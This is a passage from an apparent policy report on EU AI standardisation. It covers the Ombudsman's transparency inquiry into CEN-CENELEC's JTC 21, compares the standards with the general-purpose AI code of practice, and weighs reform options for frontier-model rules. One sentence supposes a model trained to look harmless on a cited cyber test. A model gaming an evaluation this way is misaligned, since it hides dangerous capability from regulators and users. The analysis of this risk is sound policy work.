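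The Commission did not change its position on secrecy. It argued mainly that a draft has no legal effect, so *Public.Resource.Org* does not apply to drafts or to the minutes of the meetings where experts discuss them. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, and that it therefore had to refuse access unless there was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

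The first part of this is a fair reading of the ruling, but the conclusion goes too far. The Court had to decide only about finished standards, and it did not exclude an overriding public interest in the minutes of the meetings. If the public has to wait until a standard is cited, the choices will already have been made and companies will have started to rely on them. A citizen who wants to know why the bias standard uses one measure of equality would learn the answer, if at all, too late to argue for another.

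The Commission's statement that it holds no documents is even less satisfying. Several of its officials can log in to JTC 21's folders, and they must have seen the drafts to review them. The Commission explains that the documents originate with CEN-CENELEC and remain on its platform. If that is a valid reason, officials can supervise the drafting of future EU law for years while no one can request the papers they work from.

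The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that this would exclude employees of AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of their expertise. This is a convincing objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but Corporate Europe Observatory's demand for published affiliations is much more modest, since an expert from an AI company could state her employer and stay in JTC 21. About publishing affiliations, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

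In her letter of 30 April 2026, the Ombudsman thanked the Commission for clarifying its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness, but she was not satisfied on transparency. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

She announced the outcome on 27 November 2026 and called on the Commission to take action regarding the organisations that develop the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the Commission because she has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Her findings do not bind the Commission, although ignoring them is politically damaging.

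If the Commission extends or replaces the current standardisation request, which expires in February 2027, it could add a requirement to publish the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC could refuse such a request, but they would then risk losing the work.

Changing the general law on standardisation would take longer. The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC had called for a change in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), proposing a clearer distribution of roles and better participation by civil society. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. It would increase transparency, make certain standards free to read and cut the average time for writing a standard from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal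 on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for most of the AI standards now in preparation.

### The same questions about the code

The public could follow the text of the code much more easily. The names of the chairs and vice-chairs were public, and anyone could download the three drafts and compare them. Civil society groups noticed this way that discrimination had disappeared from the main list of risks, and they could object before the chairs finished the code. If a JTC 21 draft changed in a similar way before the public enquiry, only people inside the process would see it.

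The code's drafting also had more participants, at least nominally. About seven times as many people attended its opening meeting as Corporate Europe Observatory counted in JTC 21. But most of them could only comment, while an expert in a JTC 21 working group can propose wording and argue for it until the group agrees. A small charity may have found the code's drafting easier to join than JTC 21 but harder to influence.

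Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. In the spring of 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl criticised this as privileged access for large technology companies. The AI Office shared minutes that showed other participants which subjects had come up. These were too brief for them to learn, for instance, which company had argued against compulsory outside testing, or to answer its arguments in detail.

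The Act gives some support for treating developers differently, because it lets the AI Office invite them to take part but gives civil society and academics only a supporting role. The chairs also needed facts that only developers had, such as how long an evaluation takes, which would justify separate meetings on technical questions. That need is a weaker reason for keeping the speakers anonymous, particularly when they were discussing how strict the rules should be.

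Developers could also refuse to sign the code, which gave them influence that meeting minutes could not show. A company in JTC 21 cannot make this threat, because the standard takes effect whether or not that company supports it. Its influence depends more on having enough expert staff to draft the standard.

The third draft was the last one open to written comments. Readers can see what the chairs changed after it, but they can't trace who wanted those changes.

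However, EU law allows closer scrutiny of the code's drafting than of the standards'. The AI Office is part of an EU institution, so the EU's law on access to documents covers the papers it holds on the code, with exceptions for commercial interests and other protected matters. The Ombudsman can also examine directly how the AI Office ran the process. For the standards, the access law and the Ombudsman's powers cover only the Commission, while CEN and CENELEC hold most of the documents and make most of the decisions.

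| | High-risk standards (JTC 21) | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint, plus representatives of EU-funded associations; employers not public | Participants who answered an open call; 13 named chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text |
| Company access | Company employees help write the drafts | Developers commented like others and also had separate workshops with the chairs |
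| Published documents | Work programme, newsletter and drafts at public enquiry; the Commission must disclose cited standards on request | Three drafts and the final code, free online |
| Not public | Minutes, agendas and working drafts | Who said what in the developers' workshops; versions between the third draft and the final code |
| Voting | National bodies cast weighted votes | None; the chairs decided, and companies chose whether to sign |
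| Appeal | National members can appeal within CEN and CENELEC; member states and Parliament can object to a standard; the Ombudsman can examine only the Commission's part | No appeal against the chairs' decisions; the Ombudsman can examine the AI Office's conduct |

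## Are formal standards bodies fit to handle frontier-model risks?

The case against having bodies like CEN and CENELEC set standards for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models of their time, has five parts. Standards take years to write. Few of the people who can test such models sit on standards committees. Researchers cannot yet measure the risks well enough to set limits. Committees that need consensus work slowly or settle for weak standards. And by the time a standard takes effect, developers have moved on to more capable models.

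Much of the evidence for this case comes from JTC 21. But the Commission never asked that committee to write rules for frontier models, so its delays are only indirect evidence.

### What JTC 21's record can prove

In its request under the adopted Act, the European Commission names the free movement of high-risk AI systems as one of its aims. JTC 21 recruited its experts and planned its drafts with those systems in mind. A request for standards on models would be easier to fulfil. The high-risk standards have to suit recruitment tools, exam-scoring software and surgical robots, whereas rules on frontier models would cover a few companies with fairly similar products. JTC 21 also had to start from an unfinished law, while the Act's duties for models are now settled. A committee on models could also start from the code, just as the group on quality management, which finished first, started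 from existing ISO standards.

In other ways, it would be harder to write standards for frontier models. Fewer people know how to test them, the tests are newer, and developers replace their models more often than most firms replace their recruitment software.

JTC 21's record is most useful as evidence about procedure, because every harmonised standard, whatever its subject, has to go through a public enquiry, approval by national members and an assessment by the Commission. The record is much weaker evidence of how long experts on frontier models would need to agree on a text, or how good that text would be.

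### Speed

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, and the first citation came about 41 months later, in October 2026. The chairs of the code took a little over nine months from their opening meeting to publication. These figures cover different stages of the work, so the table adds two other ways of counting.

| Period | EN 18286, the first standard | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
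| From the request or opening meeting to citation or publication | 41 months | 9 months |
| From the Act's entry into force until companies could rely on the text | 26 months | 12 months |
| From the drafters' agreed text until companies could rely on it | 12 months | 3 weeks |

The second row is the fairest comparison because it measures both periods from the day the law was final until the text became useful for compliance. On this measure, the standard took a little over twice as long as the code, rather than more than four times as long. This still understates the time spent on the standard, since its drafters had already worked on the subject for more than a year when the law became final.

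The third row shows how long the formal procedure takes. The citation of EN 18286 took effect exactly a year after its working group agreed on the text. National members and the public examined the text during that year, while the chairs of the code consulted before they finished it. Even so, the steps after the experts agreed took longer than drafting the entire code.

DIGITALEUROPE's *Less paper, more standards* (2025), a position paper from the digital industry's trade association, blames delays in European standardisation on the "persistent failure of the citation process". CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping the Future* (2025) similarly asks the Commission to cite standards faster. For EN 18286, however, nearly all of the 41 months went into drafting, the enquiry and the comments. Citation was not the main cause of delay, because it took effect only 94 days after the adoption date given in Digital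 Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

The comparison also depends on how much each process covered. After 41 months, companies had a harmonised standard for one of ten areas, while the code's chairs covered all the main duties of model providers in nine months. The standards look worse on this measure, but they have to serve many more kinds of company.

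The code's lack of detail is a point in the standards bodies' favour. The code's chairs finished quickly partly because they left the hardest questions open, such as which evaluations are good enough and how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office sent out guidance on outside evaluation only in August 2026, and the Commission's study of Commitment 8 followed in October. If the code counts as finished only when companies can tell what an adequate evaluation is, it is still unfinished. But EN 18286, which mostly concerns how a company organises itself, does not settle these questions either.

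The formal procedure was too slow for the first rules on frontier models, which had to be ready within a year, and no plausible correction changes that. Slowness is a weaker objection to standards that would replace parts of the code later, because companies could rely on the code in the meantime.

### Frontier expertise

The AI Office could appoint leading researchers to write the code of practice, whereas CEN and CENELEC depend on volunteers and were short of technical expertise even for the standards on high-risk AI systems.

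Funding could help bring more experts into standards work. The European Commission says that StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project, has given over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, and that its next call will focus on AI. That is roughly €7,800 per expert, which may pay for travel and some working time but is unlikely to attract someone whose job is testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Commission's grants to CEN and CENELEC may be more useful, since they can pay for subcontractors who fill gaps in expertise. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, proposes tax incentives for companies that take part.

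Developers might also send their best people without a subsidy if a standard on models were being written. The standard would determine when the Commission has to prove that a company broke the law, so any large developer would want to help write it. But the committee would then depend on the companies it was writing rules for, and under the present rules the names of these experts' employers would not be public.

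Several countries have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises Kristina Fort's proposal that these institutes contribute technical expertise to international standards through their countries' members. She thinks they could develop standards for measurement and management faster than the joint committee of ISO and IEC, although people may see them as less legitimate.

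In the EU, the obvious public source of expertise is the AI Office, which receives the model reports and can evaluate models itself. But its staff, as Commission officials, may only observe and advise in JTC 21. Unless the rules change, the officials who know most about the models will not be able to draft a standard on them. The shortage of expertise is therefore due as much to how CEN and CENELEC choose their drafters as to how few experts exist.

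### Measuring the risks

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for regulating frontier models, described safety standards for them as nascent and noted that there was no robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods. Three years later, GovAI still found that companies used different methods and baselines for biological risks.

At the invented company with the cyber tiers, the company's own team measured a success rate of 37%, while outside evaluators with better tools measured 44%. If a standard had set the limit at 40%, the same model would have passed the company's test and failed the outside evaluators' test.

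However, a standard can be useful without setting a limit. It could specify how many attempts testers must make, which tools the model gets, how to count refusals and how to report uncertainty. The two laboratories would then either get similar results or know why their results differed. The Joint Research Centre suggested much the same for the accuracy of high-risk systems.

Much of the framework for managing risk also exists already. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its overall structure from ISO 31000, the general risk standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk, and its techniques from IEC 31010. For the content, it gives priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. This definition avoids the problem JTC 21 had with ISO/IEC 23894, under which a company considers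 the effect on its own objectives. However, the definition does not include a method for estimating the probability that a model will help somebody carry out an attack.

Parts of the code of practice hardly depend on measuring dangerous capabilities. Encryption, access checks, incident reports and record-keeping are ordinary subjects for standards. A committee could begin with these while researchers improve the evaluations.

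Better tests would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Even if everyone agreed that releasing a model raised the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by one percentage point, someone would still have to decide whether its benefits justified this, and a technical committee has no special authority to do so. ANEC and BEUC want EU law to name subjects for which legislators must not rely on standards, such as defining fundamental rights or ethical values. The business federation BusinessEurope has a similar concern. It wants an early check on draft laws and standardisation requests, partly to keep political questions away from standards committees, according to *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. The code of practice is no better on this point, because each company sets its own risk tiers.

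The measurement problem is therefore a good reason to leave capability limits out of standards for now, but not to delay standards on reporting, security or how tests are conducted.

### Consensus as a brake or a dilution

The need for consensus slows JTC 21 down. In the AI Standards Hub article on the AI Act standards, Smith calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee structure that anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. He describes a tension between moving quickly and achieving broad consensus. A committee on frontier models could be smaller, but it would have to include developers who disagree with civil society on fundamental points, such as whether to require outside testing.

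Opponents could also weaken a standard in the final vote. In CEN, countries with more than 35% of the voting countries' combined population can block a text. France, Germany and Italy, whose governments opposed binding rules for models in 2023, together have well over 35% of the EEA's population. Their national standards bodies are separate from the governments and may vote differently, but a drafting committee would have to take all three into account.

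*CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025) maintains that consensus ensures that "quality and safety are not compromised".

It is much harder to show that consensus has diluted the AI standards, because outsiders cannot compare the working drafts. One possible example is the enquiry draft of EN 18286, which makes its annex on consulting affected people about fundamental rights optional for companies. The experts may have made it optional to reach agreement, but they may also have thought that Article 17 did not justify a stricter rule.

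The code also became weaker in places, even though its procedure had no consensus rule. For instance, the chairs dropped the performance indicators. The chairs also faced pressure that a standards committee would not, because developers were free not to sign. On this evidence, consensus clearly slows standard-setting, but the claim that it produces weaker rules than the code's procedure is unproven.

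### Revision and the pace of model development

If a revised standard took as long as EN 18286 to go from agreed text to citation, its tests would be a year old by the time companies could rely on them. CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard only every five years, although they can start earlier and have promised to begin the next version of accelerated AI standards immediately.

The code is not very quick to revise either, but its requirement that evaluations be "state-of-the-art" becomes stricter without a revision. Standards writers can use the same technique. The Commission requested standards that are "technology-neutral and performance-based", meaning they specify a result and leave the method open. A standard could require testers to use tools at least as good as a likely attacker's, and this requirement would not become outdated as tools improved. But an auditor would then have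 to judge which tools attackers are likely to have, so the standard would lose some of the precision that makes it attractive.

Another solution would be a stable standard that refers to separate test protocols, which specialists could update every few months. But the Commission assesses a particular text before it cites it, so companies could hardly claim a presumption of conformity for tests changed afterwards. The medical device sector has faced a milder version of this problem. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, an approach based on "state-of-the-art" standards emerged there while companies waited for harmonised ones. Developers of frontier models could do the same, but they would give up the main legal advantage of a harmonised standard.

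Standards bodies have more trouble answering this objection than the other four, at least for the content of dangerous-capability tests. The objection is weak for subjects that change slowly, such as who in a company is responsible for risk.

### What the code lacks

Above all, a standard would add a presumption of conformity, so a developer that followed the standard would no longer have to persuade the AI Office that its approach was adequate. Developers would not have to sign anything either, so companies like Meta, which rejected the code, could use a standard without endorsing the code's other demands.

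However, the presumption of conformity makes mistakes in a standard more harmful. If a cited standard contained a cyber test and a developer trained its model to look harmless on it, the Commission would have to prove the evaluation inadequate or formally restrict the citation while customers were already using the model. A weak standard could therefore protect a dangerous release better than a weak code. This is the best argument for waiting until a test has been shown to work before putting it into a standard.

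Standards also have a settled revision procedure. Members of a standards body know who may propose a change, who must answer comments and what majority they need, and the old version keeps its legal effect until the Commission changes the citation. For the code, the Act only requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a review. It does not specify who should write the next version, whether the same chairs should return or what happens if half the signatories reject it.

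A harmonised standard should contain clauses that an auditor can check, whereas the code of practice is vague about the decision to release a model. Standards writers would face the same scientific uncertainty as the code's drafters, but they would have to settle more of the wording before the Commission accepted their text.

### Code first, standards later

The Commission wants to test the code before it requests standards on models. This approach fits the view of Sebastian Hallensleben, former chair of JTC 21, that standardisation needs a certain technical maturity. It also lets officials learn which commitments work in practice before any of them carries a presumption of conformity.

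*Frontier AI Regulation* also treated the field as immature but drew a different conclusion about what to do next. It called on policymakers to start sustained processes with many stakeholders, keep refining the standards, and urgently direct money and talent to them. Starting later would delay usable standards, and test methods do not mature without work.

JTC 21 could in principle start work on frontier-model risks without waiting for a Commission request, as CEN and CENELEC do with most of their standards. But in September 2025 their Technical Boards barred it from registering new projects not directly linked to the request on high-risk systems. One draft already on its list, ISO/IEC 23282 on language processing, covers a related subject, though JTC 21 intends it to support the accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, which has little to do with whether a model can help someone build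 a weapon.

Work outside the standards bodies can also help prepare for a standard. A standard could draw on the AI Office's guidance on outside evaluation, the work of the Signatory Taskforce and GovAI's proposed format for reporting biological risks. If the Commission wants to request standards later, asking companies to use common formats now would save time.

### Specifications written by the Commission

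The Commission could also write the rules itself as common specifications. This option is more appealing for frontier models than for most products, because the AI Office has relevant staff, a scientific panel and access to confidential model reports. The Commission would not need consensus among companies, and providers that followed its rules would be presumed to comply with the obligations those rules cover.

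The Commission has sought wider powers of this kind in other product laws. Ashton reports that industry objected and that negotiators reached a compromise on 9 June 2026. The Commission may use the power without first asking the standards bodies only "as a measure of last resort". It must explain which alternatives failed, and the power is limited to 48 months. The AI Act has its own rules on common specifications, so the deal matters here mainly as a sign of how cautious Parliament and the Council are.

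DIGITALEUROPE wanted the Commission to withdraw the general extension of these powers, arguing that the extension would sideline a proven system. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's trade board Kommerskollegium, warns that adopting such rules before standardisation is reformed could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The board also considers the copyright questions unresolved, which matters if the Commission wants to reuse parts of an ISO or IEC text.

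ANEC takes a position between the two camps. It wants standards to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, with the Commission having final responsibility for whether they comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also wants a permanent group of experts from several disciplines inside the Commission to assess standards, replacing the current consultants. Ashton describes this as a replacement for the whole system of harmonised standards, but ANEC writes in its own summary that it wants to strengthen the system rather than overhaul it. A permanent group that could assess a standard on model evaluations could also help write one if the standards bodies failed to do so.

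Under the Act this route would be slow, because it opens only after a request for standards on models has failed.

### International standards

A developer usually offers the same model in many countries and would prefer to test it once. Orgalim wants European standards to stay closely aligned with international ones, partly so that they reflect the state of the art. *International Agreements on AI Safety* expects ISO and IEC to continue their work on AI, and Fort's proposal would give both bodies access to the safety institutes' knowledge.

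An international standard would still have to fit the AI Act before it could give a presumption of conformity in Europe. JTC 21 found that guidance on managing an organisation could not replace requirements on a product. The gap between international standards and the Act might be smaller for frontier models, because the Act's duties on them are short and much of the work, such as testing for cyber capabilities, is the same everywhere. ISO and IEC would be well suited to agreeing on terms, test protocols and reporting formats, but less suited to deciding how much risk Europeans should accept, and their committees need consensus too.

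### The reform proposed in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012. At a hearing in March, Guillaume Roty, head of its standards policy unit, had called the revision a core element of the EU's competitiveness plan, according to EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). The proposal concerns standards that the Commission requests, about 3,650 of the 27,000 in force, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026).

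EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) gives the main changes:

- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests,
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback",
- wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system,
- interim documents that companies can use to support conformity before the full standard is ready,
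- contributions from other standards organisations if a need is urgent or highly specialised.

Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes the deadlines as binding and says the Commission would monitor progress in real time on a digital platform. The Commission also wants an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering", according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*.

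Even the Commission's target of four years for an average standard under the reformed system would be too slow for frontier models. The first AI standard, JTC 21's EN 18286, took less than three and a half years from request to citation, and almost everyone involved considered it late. The Commission's target is slower than that, unless it counts from a much earlier starting point.

Shortening the formal steps would help only a little. Orgalim wants binding timelines of 9 to 12 months for standardisation requests, shorter votes and no separate translation period. Removing the translation period would save CEN about eight of the 25 weeks it needs to prepare and hold an enquiry. Orgalim also opposes penalties for drafting delays, and without penalties it is unclear why binding deadlines would work better than the two that CEN and CENELEC missed on AI.

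The last three changes on the list are more promising for frontier models. If the Commission could send a request to a more specialised body, it would not have to rely on whichever experts national organisations nominate. An interim document on evaluations could be in use while a committee worked on the full standard. A test protocol from outside the European system might support compliance without JTC 21 having to redevelop it. The conditions for these changes are still undecided, including how much legal protection an interim document would give. Granting a presumption of conformity to an untested interim method would again risk giving legal protection to a weak test.

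Another part of the reform could work against this. ABC Color reports that the EU could depart explicitly from international standards and, for sensitive products, limit participation to organisations from the EU or like-minded countries, with the Commission deciding case by case. Many of the companies with the most advanced models are American, and a European standard on testing those models would be worse without their engineers. The EU could count the United States as like-minded, but developers elsewhere might still be excluded.

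In December 2026, the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* by SBS and two other business associations welcomed the reform's aims but called for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies. Few of these companies develop frontier models, but many build products on them and need information from the developers. ANEC warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. A specialised body might know more about frontier models than JTC 21 but still leave out most of the people those models affect.
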